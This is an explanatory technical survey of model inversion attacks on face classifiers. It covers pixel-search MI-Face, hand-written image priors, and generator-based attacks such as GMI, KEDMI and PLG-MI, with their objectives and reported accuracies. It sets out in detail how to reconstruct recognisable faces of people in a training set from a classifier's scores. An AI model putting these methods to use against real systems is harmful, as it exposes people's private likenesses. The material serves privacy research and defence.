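# Model inversion attacks on image classifiers: recovering faces by optimisation and by trained inverse networks

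## What model inversion recovers, and the setting it needs

Model inversion is a privacy attack on trained machine-learning models. The attacker starts from a model's output and looks for inputs that could have produced it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes this as trying to "run the model backward". If the model is a classifier that recognises people, an attacker who has never seen its training photographs can produce a picture of somebody's face.

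*Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model inversion from other attacks on training data, which have different aims or need different material. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In gradient inversion, the attacker sees the gradients (the correction signals) that several parties exchange while training a model together, and uses them to reconstruct the parties' inputs.

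### From a photograph to a confidence score

The target classifier, the network under attack, assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. In the cases that matter most here, each class is one person. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) give a typical example in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*. They took 48,579 photographs of 530 people from the FaceScrub dataset, cropped each one to the face and shrank it to a 64×64-pixel grey image. The classifier they trained on these images identified the right person in 85.7 per cent of the photographs held back for testing.

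Take one of those photographs. It enters the network as 4,096 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. Successive layers turn the pixels into features, and the last layer turns the features into 530 raw scores, one per person. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

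where $z_i$ is the logit for person $i$. Suppose there were only three people, with logits of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Those percentages are the confidence scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest.

Confidence scores always add up to 100 per cent over the people in the training set, even when the input is a photograph of a stranger or a teapot. A score of 99 per cent therefore means that one class beat the other 529 by a wide margin, not that the image looks like the person, or even like a face. This makes it difficult to work back from a score to a face.

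### Why there is no single way back

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for an output of the classifier. In the formulation that Zhou and colleagues use, inversion is an attempt to approximate $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of each possible image given the output. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

When $y$ is a person's class, the first part, $p(y \mid x)$, is the classifier's confidence score for that person on image $x$. The second part, $p(x)$, is how plausible $x$ is as a photograph of anybody. The classifier doesn't provide this, so the attacker must. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) make essentially this split in *The Secret Revealer* and suggest learning the second part from public photographs. Any constraint that favours plausible images, from a simple penalty on jagged pixels to a model learned from public photographs, is an image prior.

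The method is easiest to see in the work that gave model inversion its name, which did not involve images. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from age, height, medical history and two genes. The attacker wants to infer which variant of a gene the patient has. The attacker can run the model, and knows the patient's actual stable dose, some background facts about the patient and how common each value of each attribute is. The attacker runs the model with each possible variant, giving more weight to variants whose predicted dose is close to the real one and to variants that are common in the population, then guesses the variant with the most weight.

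At best, this attack identified the right variant 58 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for guessing without the model. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 per cent better than the attack. The attack was only about 4 per cent more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients, so most of the gain came from a link between genes and dose that holds for warfarin patients generally. A patient who had refused to join the study would have been nearly as exposed. Face classifiers are different, because they have a class for a person only if that person's photographs were in the training set.

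*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to faces, replacing the trial of every value with a guided search over pixels. The warfarin attacker has only three variants of one gene and six combinations of the other to try. Trying every possible image is infeasible, because a 64×64 grey image with 256 levels of brightness per pixel has $256^{4096}$ possible values, a number nearly ten thousand digits long.

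Besides its size, the problem is difficult because its answer isn't unique, which makes it ill-posed. The FaceScrub classifier takes in 4,096 numbers and returns 530 confidence scores, of which only 529 are independent because they sum to one. Around any photograph, there are therefore at least 3,567 independent ways to change the pixels slightly that, to a first approximation, leave every score unchanged. An attacker who wants only a high score for one person has even less information, with a single number to constrain the whole image.

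*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows three generated images that look very different from one another and lack the target person's characteristic features. The classifier gave all three a score close to 1.0 for that person. An attacker with nothing else to go by could hardly tell such failures from a success.

The counting argument overstates the attacker's difficulty. Nearly all of those $256^{4096}$ images are static, so an attacker who can rule out everything that isn't a face eliminates almost all of them. That leaves the plausible faces that the classifier scores in the same way. We can't tell from counting pixels how many of these faces there are, or whether any are close to the real person's.

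### Two families of attack

Optimisation-based inversion searches for an image directly, and starts afresh for every target. Zhou and colleagues write the general objective as

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $f$ is the target classifier, $L$ measures the mismatch between its output on the candidate image and the output the attacker wants, and $R$ is a penalty on implausible images. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R$ relative to $L$. If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence score for the target person, $R$ is the negative logarithm of $p(x)$ and $\lambda$ is 1, then by Bayes' rule the image that minimises the sum is the most probable image given the class.

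Training-based inversion builds a second network, the inverse network, which takes the classifier's outputs and returns images. The attacker sends a large number of public photographs through the target classifier and records the scores for each. The inverse network $g$ then learns to rebuild each photograph $a$ from its scores, by minimising the average error over all of them:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\,\big\lVert g(f(a)) - a \big\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

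The prior in this formula comes from the choice of training photographs rather than from a separate penalty for implausible images, because a network trained only to rebuild faces will tend to produce faces. Many faces can still share a classifier output, in which case the reconstruction with the lowest squared error is their average, which is blurred.

Yang and colleagues give a figure of about six seconds of GPU time per image for one early search method, against five milliseconds for an early inverse network. But the inverse network needs photographs, queries and training before it can produce anything. A search may well take less work overall for one or two targets, but almost certainly not for thousands of outputs.

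### A person's face, or one particular photograph

Yang and colleagues define two meanings of "recovering a face". In the first, the attacker picks a person in the training set and tries to produce an image that represents that person's class. This class-representative image need not match any existing photograph. In the second, the attacker has obtained the classifier's scores for a photograph and tries to rebuild that photograph, which may never have been in the training set. Yang and colleagues have in mind people who post the scores an online service gave their face, without suspecting that the scores might be used to reconstruct the picture.

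The two goals formally differ only in a constraint. In both, the attacker wants the most plausible face, as judged by faces in general. An attacker rebuilding a particular input needs a face for which the classifier's output equals the observed scores, while an attacker representing a class only needs a face that scores high for the chosen person. In the FaceScrub case, the first constraint can include 529 numbers about one specific photograph, with traces of its pose and lighting, whereas the second only specifies who the person is.

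Surveys disagree on how much of the training data model inversion recovers. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, write that it lets an adversary "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its guide to attacks on machine learning that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training images but "cannot directly reconstruct the training data". For class-representative images, NIST's account is the more accurate one. In the version of FaceScrub that Yang and colleagues used, the 530 people have about ninety photographs each, and a request for "person 217" doesn't single out any one of them. Struppek and colleagues say that they aren't trying to recreate the originals. Some attacks do recover individual training records, but they can require a lot of prior knowledge. In one that NIST describes, the attacker already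 has information about every other record in the training set.

### What the attacker has to hold

How an attack proceeds depends first on what the attacker can see of the target classifier. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which give for each of the 4,096 pixels how much the target person's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One gradient computation therefore shows how to adjust the whole image to raise the score. With score-only access, the attacker can submit images and read the confidence scores, which is enough to tell which of two candidates scores higher, but not how to change the image next. With label-only access, the attacker receives only a name, so an image that almost passes for the target person gets the same answer as one that is nowhere close. Many authors use "black-box" for both score-only and label-only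 access, which can hide a large difference in difficulty.

Struppek and colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access by pointing to hacks, leaks, dishonest cloud providers, and phones that unlock by face recognition, where someone could steal the model without stealing any photographs. An attacker may also be able to download the model, since the 2015 face study found that some commercial services let owners choose whether others could download their models or only query them. An inverse network doesn't need the weights, because its training uses only the scores. Search in its basic form does need them, and in 2019 Yang and colleagues treated this as a fixed limit of all search attacks. Later attackers found ways to search with scores alone, and then with labels alone.

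Nearly every attack on a modern face classifier also relies on public images, which are photographs of other people's faces that the attacker can collect from the internet. The public images must exclude the target, because otherwise a good reconstruction might come from the target's own photographs rather than from the classifier. Yang and colleagues drew their public images from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, after removing the 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub. That left 195,727 images of 9,881 people. Zhang and colleagues split CelebA itself, training the target classifier on 30,000 images of 1,000 people and taking the public images from the rest. In both set-ups, the attacker can learn what faces look like in general from the public images, but has to get the target's distinguishing features from the classifier.

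An inverse network uses the public images as training examples. Search attacks usually use them to train a generator, a network that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. The usual method trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, until the two are hard to distinguish. A latent code drawn at random then gives a random face. The attacker can search over latent codes instead of pixels, which excludes most of the static from the start. Zhang and colleagues score each code by how strongly the classifier assigns the resulting face to the target and how realistic the face is, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) still sets up the problem with the same two terms. The search can only find faces the generator is able to make, so if the public faces differ too much from the private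 ones, the target's face may not be among them.

Researchers mostly measure an attack's success by attack accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the target identity. The evaluator must be a different network from the target classifier because a search can end on meaningless patterns that happen to score well on the target classifier. Even a separate evaluator can misidentify a face.

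## Searching over pixels for an image the classifier accepts

MI-Face, the 2015 face attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, is the simplest kind of optimisation-based inversion. It starts with a blank image and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the classifier's confidence score for the target person. This worked on the small classifiers they tried, but on deep networks the same procedure produces unrecognisable images that score very highly.

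### MI-Face line by line

The attacker knows which class belongs to the target and, in the basic version, has white-box access. The algorithm begins by defining a cost, which the search then tries to make as small as possible:

$$c(x) = 1 - f_k(x) + a(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the confidence score for the target person $k$ on image $x$, and $a(x)$ is an optional term for anything else the attacker knows. In one variant of the attack, the attacker has a blurred photograph and wants to identify the person in it, so $a(x)$ includes information from that photograph. An attacker who knows only the target's name sets $a(x)$ to zero, which reduces the cost function to $1 - f_k(x)$.

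The starting image $x_0$ has every pixel at zero. Each round of the search computes a new image from the last one:

$$x_i = \text{Process}\big(x_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla c(x_{i-1})\big)$$

Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient $\nabla c$ brightens pixels where more brightness raises the target's score and darkens pixels where it lowers the score. The step size $\eta$ was 0.1 in the experiments. "Process" is an optional cleanup of the image between steps, such as removing noise.

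The search runs for at most 5,000 steps. It stops early if the current cost is at least as high as all of the previous 100, since it is no longer making progress. It also stops if the cost crosses a threshold, which Fredrikson and colleagues set at 0.99. The algorithm then returns the lowest-cost image it found.

The threshold rule can't be right as published. In the pseudocode, the search stops once the cost is 0.99 or lower, but according to the accompanying text it stops once the cost is 0.99 or higher. If a classifier of forty people gives each of them the same score on a blank image, that score is 2.5 per cent, so the cost starts at 0.975 and the pseudocode would end the search after one step. The rule in the text would only stop searches that were going badly. Presumably the search was meant to stop when the confidence score reaches 0.99, which means a cost of 0.01.

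The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library of attacks and defences, includes a version of MI-Face. Its default settings keep the 0.99 threshold, the window of 100 steps and the step size of 0.1, but double the maximum number of steps to 10,000. According to its documentation, the method applies to any classifier with continuous inputs and available gradients, not only to face recognition.

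### A classifier with four pixels

A small classifier shows what the search recovers. It takes four pixels as input and has three classes and no hidden layers, so the logit for each class is a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights are (2, 0, 0, 1) for class 1, (0, 2, 0, 1) for class 2 and (0, 0, 2, 1) for class 3. Each of the first three pixels counts towards only one class, while the fourth counts equally towards all three, like a bright patch of forehead that everybody in the training set has.

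On a blank image all three logits are zero, and each class gets a confidence score of 0.33. For a classifier of this kind, the gradient of class 1's score is

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1\Big(w_1 - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)$$

where $w_j$ and $p_j$ are the weights and the score of class $j$. The sum is the average of the three sets of weights, (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1). Subtracting it from class 1's own weights leaves (1.33, −0.67, −0.67, 0), and multiplying by a third gives (0.44, −0.22, −0.22, 0). Take one step of size 1 in that direction, and let the processing step clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The new image is (0.44, 0, 0, 0), and the confidence score for class 1 rises from 0.33 to about 0.55.

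A second step takes the first pixel to 0.94 and the score to 0.77. A third takes the pixel to its limit of 1 and the score to 0.79, after which nothing can change further.

The fourth pixel never changes, because brightening it would raise all three logits by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The search therefore recovers only what distinguishes a class from the others. In a face classifier, the classes share much of what makes a picture look like a face, so the search leaves that out.

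### Forty people, three classifiers

Fredrikson and colleagues ran MI-Face on the AT&T database of faces, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Each photograph has 10,304 pixels, and the lighting, expressions and presence of glasses vary. They used seven photographs of each person for training and three for testing.

They attacked three kinds of classifier. Softmax regression, like the four-pixel example, has no hidden layers. The multilayer perceptron has one hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the logits. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, each of which learns to compress its input into a code from which the input can be rebuilt.

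| Classifier | Test error | Average steps per attack | Average time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes |
| Denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes |

The three models made nine, five and four mistakes on 120 test photographs, a small difference compared with the gap in the number of search steps. Searches on the autoencoder averaged 4,729 steps, so most of them must have run to the 5,000-step limit or close to it.

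The processing step left the image unchanged in the attacks on the first two classifiers. MI-Face used denoising and sharpening filters only against the autoencoder, although Yang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both describe the filters as part of MI-Face in general. In the autoencoder attack, the attacker searches over the 1,000 numbers in the first hidden layer instead of over pixels. After every step, the algorithm decodes those numbers into a picture, removes noise, sharpens it and encodes it again. Fredrikson and colleagues found that this removed much of the noise and brought pixel brightness closer to that of the training photographs.

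To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, they hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, a worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and had to pick the matching person or answer that the person wasn't there. The target was among the five in 80 per cent of the tasks. The classifier had not trained on these photographs of the target, so workers couldn't succeed just by spotting a copied picture.

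Workers did best with the reconstructions from softmax regression, answering correctly 75 per cent of the time overall and identifying the target up to 87 per cent of the time when the target was present. Random guessing among six answers would be correct about 17 per cent of the time. The multilayer perceptron produced only a faint outline of a face and the autoencoder a blurrier one, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance on both.

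The introduction to the same paper gives higher figures for softmax regression: above 80 per cent on average, and close to 95 per cent for "skilled" workers, who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75 per cent right. The 95 per cent figure is therefore high partly because it leaves out the people who did badly. The task was also fairly easy because the researchers chose the other faces at random, so a beard or glasses may sometimes have been enough to identify the person. Still, 75 per cent is far too high to be luck, and the attacker had started with only a name and a classifier.

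Why did the crudest classifier give the best pictures? The answer is in how softmax regression learns. Each training step adds a fraction of the target's photographs to the target's weights, and subtracts a fraction of everybody else's. If all the weights start at zero, the finished weights for person $k$ are a weighted sum of the training photographs themselves:

$$w_k = \sum_n a_n x_n$$

The coefficient $a_n$ is positive when photograph $x_n$ shows person $k$ and negative when it shows somebody else, so the weights are a composite portrait of the target minus a composite of the other 39 people. If the classifier adds no constant to the logits, the first gradient step from a blank image produces a faint copy of this composite. That would explain why the search needed only five or six steps. It also suggests that the attack succeeded more because of softmax regression than because of the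 search, since the attacker could almost read the pictures directly from the weights.

### What happens on deep networks

Most image classifiers since then have been convolutional networks, which pass the image through many layers of small filters. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) describes an early test of the 2015 attack, with exact gradients, on a small convolutional network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The attack worked on multilayer perceptrons but produced no clear digits from the convolutional network. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a convolutional face classifier.

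The most thorough replication is by Zhang and colleagues, who attacked three deep face classifiers, each trained on 1,000 people, by searching over pixels with no image prior. The target classifiers assigned the resulting images to the right people, but attack accuracy was zero on all three. Counting an attack as successful if the target was among the evaluator's five best guesses raised accuracy to only 1 per cent for two classifiers and left it at 0 per cent for the third.

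The images showed very little else about the person either. Zhang and colleagues trained separate classifiers to judge attributes such as gender from a face, and the gender classifier was right on 47 per cent of these images, about the same as chance. Even when the search started from a blurred photograph of the target instead of a blank image, attack accuracy was only 0 or 1 per cent. A network trained on public images to restore blurred faces, without using the target classifier, reached 6 per cent.

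The search failed less completely on simpler images. On handwritten digits it reached 40 per cent, where guessing among the five private classes would give 20. On chest X-rays in seven classes it reached 14 per cent, the same as guessing.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The loss of a deep network has many local minima where a search can get stuck, and the problem is ill-posed. Ill-posedness probably matters more, because the searches did find images that the classifiers assigned to the right person, but those images showed no recognisable person.

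Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already encountered this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and used its gradient to adjust an image's pixels until the network's confidence in a chosen class reached 99.99 per cent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Mutating images at random and keeping the ones that scored best produced similar confidence scores without gradients.

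Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. Every possible image falls on one side or another of those boundaries, including the vast majority that resemble no photograph. The region that belongs to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the part of it that contains pictures of starfish. A search that starts from a blank image and moves away from the boundary is not guided toward that small part.

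Some of their images did contain traces of the class. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. As with the four-pixel classifier, the search only had to find features that separate one class from the rest. Many images repeated the same feature. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the confidence score often fell slightly, which suggests that the network was responding more to local details than to an object's overall arrangement, which matters a great deal for a face.

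The large number of pixels makes this problem worse. Suppose that changing any one pixel from black to white changes the target's logit by only 0.1. In an image of 10,304 pixels, shifting every pixel by a hundredth of that range, in whichever direction raises the logit, adds 10.3 to it. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the target's odds by nearly 30,000, and the change to the image would be hard to see. The same arithmetic applies to softmax regression, but there the pattern of small shifts is the composite portrait, so a stronger version of it looks like a person. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, and the pattern it gives at a blank image needn't look like anything recognisable.

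Face-recognition networks have the same problem. *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* (2016) deals with FaceNet, which turns a face into a list of numbers instead of choosing a class. Many good pictures of a person, in different poses, should give the same numbers, but so do far more unacceptable images, such as noise or scattered fragments of faces. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, though classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes can behave better.

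### Image priors written by hand

If the classifier can't rule out static, the attacker can add a penalty that does. The first such penalties came from network visualisation, where the aim was to see what a network had learned rather than to expose anyone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had used almost the same search as MI-Face two years earlier, on a network trained on ImageNet. They looked for the image that solves

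$$\arg\max_x\; z_k(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and the second term penalises large pixel values. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result at the end.

They chose the logit because a search can raise a confidence score just by lowering the other classes' logits, and using the confidence score gave less clear pictures. In the four-pixel example, the shared fourth pixel appears only when the search uses the logit, whose gradient for class 1 is (2, 0, 0, 1). With $\lambda = 1$, the best image is half the weights, (1, 0, 0, 0.5). Without the penalty there would be no best image, because the logit could grow without limit.

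Simonyan and colleagues got recognisable parts of objects out of a deep network, such as dogs' faces and foxes' ears. Recovering one person's face is harder for an attacker, because any dog's face will do for the class "dog", but a picture of one person must have that person's features in the right places.

The squared penalty belongs to a family called the $\alpha$-norm:

$$R_\alpha(x) = \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha$$

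Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ after subtracting the mean. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, preferred $\alpha = 6$ to the usual 2. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty is small for pixels within the normal range and large for those outside it. But it treats each pixel separately, so shuffling a photograph's pixels into static doesn't change its $\alpha$-norm.

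Total variation deals with this by comparing neighbours:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{p}\big(h_p^2 + v_p^2\big)^{\beta/2}$$

For each pixel $p$, $h_p$ is the difference in value between $p$ and the next pixel along its row, and $v_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the next pixel down its column. Static has large differences almost everywhere, so it gets a heavy penalty. The exponent $\beta$ determines how the penalty treats edges. Suppose a row of pixels goes from 0 to 1, either in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 in both cases, so a sharp edge is penalised no more than a gradual slope. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting also left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the slope. This removed the spikes but also blurred the edges.

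Blurring has much the same purpose, but works as a processing step between gradient steps instead of as a penalty. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x_{i,j} \leftarrow \sum_{u,v} G_\sigma(u,v)\,x_{i-u,\,j-v}, \qquad G_\sigma(u,v) \propto e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

A larger $\sigma$ averages over a wider area and removes more fine detail. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a visualisation tool that combines blurring with the squared penalty and sets pixels with small values or small gradients to zero. Zeroing these pixels removes clutter that contributes little to the score.

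None of these priors contains any information about faces. Under the $\alpha$-norm and total variation, the most plausible image is a uniform grey rectangle. These priors can help the search avoid noise, but a smooth blur can score as well as a portrait, and increasing their weight only makes the blur smoother. *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (2017) calls the results of such searches "intriguing, but not realistic".

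The most effective prior of this kind takes its information from the network itself. Many deep networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network during training. To do this, they keep a running record of each feature's mean and variance over the training images, and the record stays in the finished network. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, penalise a batch of candidate images if its features have different statistics:

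$$R_{\text{stats}}(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert \mu_l(x) - m_l \big\rVert_2 + \sum_l \big\lVert \sigma^2_l(x) - v_l \big\rVert_2$$

For each layer $l$, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the means and variances of the features across the batch, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the stored values. An attacker with white-box access can read $m_l$ and $v_l$ directly and needs no public images.

Yin and colleagues measured how much the images had captured by training a new network on them and testing it on real photographs. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. A network trained on images from a search with no prior was right 14 per cent of the time. Adding total variation and the squared penalty to the search raised this to 30 per cent, and matching the stored statistics raised it to 91 per cent. The original network scored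 95 per cent.

The gap was as wide on ImageNet. Four other networks recognised 7 to 28 per cent of the images made with the smoothness penalties alone, and 80 to 94 per cent of those that also matched the statistics. Pixel search on a deep network can therefore produce convincing pictures of a class, but it is slow. Generating 215,000 images took 2,800 hours of GPU time, or about 47 seconds each.

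These were pictures of volcanoes, bears and cheeseburgers, and a convincing picture of a volcano can show any volcano. The stored statistics are averages over the whole training set. In a classifier of 1,000 people, they describe all 1,000 faces together, so anything specific to the target still has to come from the class score. They are also averages over every position in the image, so they record how strongly a feature such as an eye tends to appear, but not where it belongs. A generator trained on public faces can supply that arrangement.

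## Searching inside a face generator

The best of the pixel searches, which matches the network's stored feature statistics, does badly on faces. In *MIRROR*, An, Tao and colleagues tried this method, by Yin and colleagues, on face classifiers. With the default settings, it produced images that looked like random noise. After tuning, some facial features appeared, but faces overlapped and eyes were in the wrong places. Adding hand-written rules, such as requiring exactly two eyes and one nose in the right position, still gave worse results than using a generator.

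Zhang and colleagues introduced the generator to these attacks in 2019 with generative model inversion (GMI), which searches over latent codes instead of pixels. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, whereas a latent code may have only 100, and nearly every code produces something like a face.

### The two stages of GMI

In the first stage, the generator $G$ trains against a discriminator $D$, which gives each image a score for realism. The public photographs need no labels. The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

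$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a public photograph and $z$ is a latent code of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between its scores for real and generated faces, and adjusts the generator to close it.

Zhang and colleagues also reward the generator for diversity, which they measure with the target classifier:

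$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

$F$ stands for the features that the classifier computes from an image before it produces logits. If every generated face had the same features, they would all get the same score, and the scores could not guide the search. The diversity term favours a generator that produces faces with different features from different codes.

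The second stage keeps both networks fixed and searches for the code

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; \Big[ -D(G(z)) \;-\; \lambda \log f_k(G(z)) \Big]$$

where $f_k$ is the confidence score for the target. The first term is the realism loss and the second is the identity loss. With white-box access, the attacker can trace the gradient from the score back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the code. The search starts from five random codes, takes 1,500 steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

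Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on the identity loss, to 100. Raising the confidence score from 50 to 99 per cent then lowers the objective by about 68, so the identity loss dominates unless the discriminator's scores vary very widely. Most of the realism probably comes from the generator, not from the realism loss.

### How well GMI worked

Zhang and colleagues tested GMI on the same three classifiers as pixel search: VGG16 and ResNet-152, which are general-purpose image networks, and face.evoLVe, a specialised face recogniser. The public images were photographs of other people in CelebA, all cropped to 64×64 pixels. The evaluator was trained first on a much larger set of celebrity photographs and then on the 1,000 private people, whom it identified with 96 per cent accuracy.

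| Target classifier | Pixel search | GMI | GMI, counting the evaluator's five best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 46% | 76% |

Guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The improvement of "about 75%" in the paper's abstract comes from the last column, where pixel search scored 1 per cent on face.evoLVe. The evaluator has the same basic design as the face.evoLVe target, which may have raised the score in that row slightly.

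Zhang and colleagues also generated realistic faces without using the target classifier, and attack accuracy was zero, so realism alone doesn't explain these results. The GMI faces also had more of the target's general traits than those from pixel search. A separate gender classifier was right on 74 per cent of the GMI faces, compared with 47 per cent for pixel search.

GMI did much better when the attacker already had part of the picture. With the middle of the target's face blocked out, it reached 78 to 82 per cent, depending on the target classifier. A network that filled in the gap using only public faces still reached 34 per cent, because the uncovered part of the photograph already contains some identifying information.

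### Using the classifier to train the generator

GMI's diversity term uses the classifier's features but not its classes, so the generator learns little about which details distinguish one private person from another. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, add this information through the discriminator. Their attack, KEDMI, first runs every public photograph through the target classifier and records all the confidence scores.

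A stranger's photograph might get 60 per cent for person 12, 25 per cent for person 340 and small percentages for everybody else. As identifications these are all wrong, but they do record which private people the stranger resembles in the features the classifier uses. Chen and colleagues call such a list a soft label. Their discriminator has to reproduce the soft labels as well as tell real photographs from generated ones, so its loss includes the term

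$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k f_k(x) \log D_k(x)$$

where $D_k(x)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to person $k$. To keep this loss low, the discriminator has to learn the details that the target classifier relies on. The generator then trains to match the average features of real photographs in one of the discriminator's inner layers, which gives it a reason to produce those details too. A small extra term favours faces that the target classifier assigns confidently to one person, as it would its own training photographs.

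With 64×64 images and a similar split of CelebA, KEDMI reached 72 per cent accuracy on VGG16 and 81 per cent on both ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe. Chen and colleagues re-ran GMI on the same classifiers and got 21, 32 and 31 per cent, all lower than Zhang and colleagues had reported. On VGG16, soft labels alone raised GMI's accuracy from 21 to 35 per cent, and adding the term for confident faces raised it to 43. A change to the search accounted for the rest of the increase to 72 per cent.

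Access to several classifiers trained on the same people also helped. When Chen and colleagues attacked all three classifiers at once, KEDMI reached 95 per cent and GMI 67 per cent. A face that scores well on one classifier for the wrong reasons is less likely to do so on all three.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, use the classifier more directly. For each of the 1,000 private people, their attack, PLG-MI, finds the 30 public photographs with the highest classifier scores for that person and labels them with that person's number (a pseudo-label). The people in these photographs usually share some obvious traits with the target, such as gender, hair colour and skin tone, but are easy to tell apart from the target.

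The attacker then trains a conditional generator, which takes a person's number $y$ as well as a latent code. Its loss is

$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z,y),\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(A(G(z,y))),\,y\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards faces that pass for public photographs with the pseudo-label $y$. In the second, $A$ is a random crop, flip, rotation or colour change, and $L$ measures how far the classifier's output is from class $y$. So before the search for person 217 begins, the generator has already learned to turn the input number 217 into faces that score well for that person. The search can then keep the number fixed and look only through codes for that person.

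Fang and colleagues list other attacks that use pseudo-labels to train either discriminators or surrogate copies of the target classifier. This works because the target classifier supplies labels that the public photographs lack.

PLG-MI's accuracy on CelebA was 97 per cent on VGG16 (compared with 63 for KEDMI), 100 on ResNet-152 (compared with 74) and 99 on face.evoLVe (compared with 74). Part of this gain came from a better loss function for the search. Yuan and colleagues concluded that splitting one dataset into private and public halves had become too easy a test.

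Training a generator for each target takes time, so they also tested one generator against several classifiers. The public photographs here came from FaceScrub. A generator trained with ResNet-152 reached 68 per cent against ResNet-152, while one trained with VGG16 reached 81 per cent against the same target. None of the three classifiers was most vulnerable to the generator trained with it. A generator may pick up some quirks of the classifier it trains with, and a search on that classifier may then exploit those quirks instead of improving the likeness.

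### Searching for many faces at once

GMI returns one code per search, although many different faces should count as the same person. KEDMI's other change was to look for a distribution of codes:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The search adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ so that faces from random draws of $\epsilon$ score well on average. Each new draw then gives another face without repeating the search. The faces that Chen and colleagues show vary in pose, expression, hair and beard.

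On VGG16 this change alone raised accuracy from 21 to 47 per cent, a slightly larger gain than soft labels and the term for confident faces gave together. Chen and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps the noise steers the search towards a region where most nearby codes give a good likeness, rather than towards a single code that happens to exploit the classifier.

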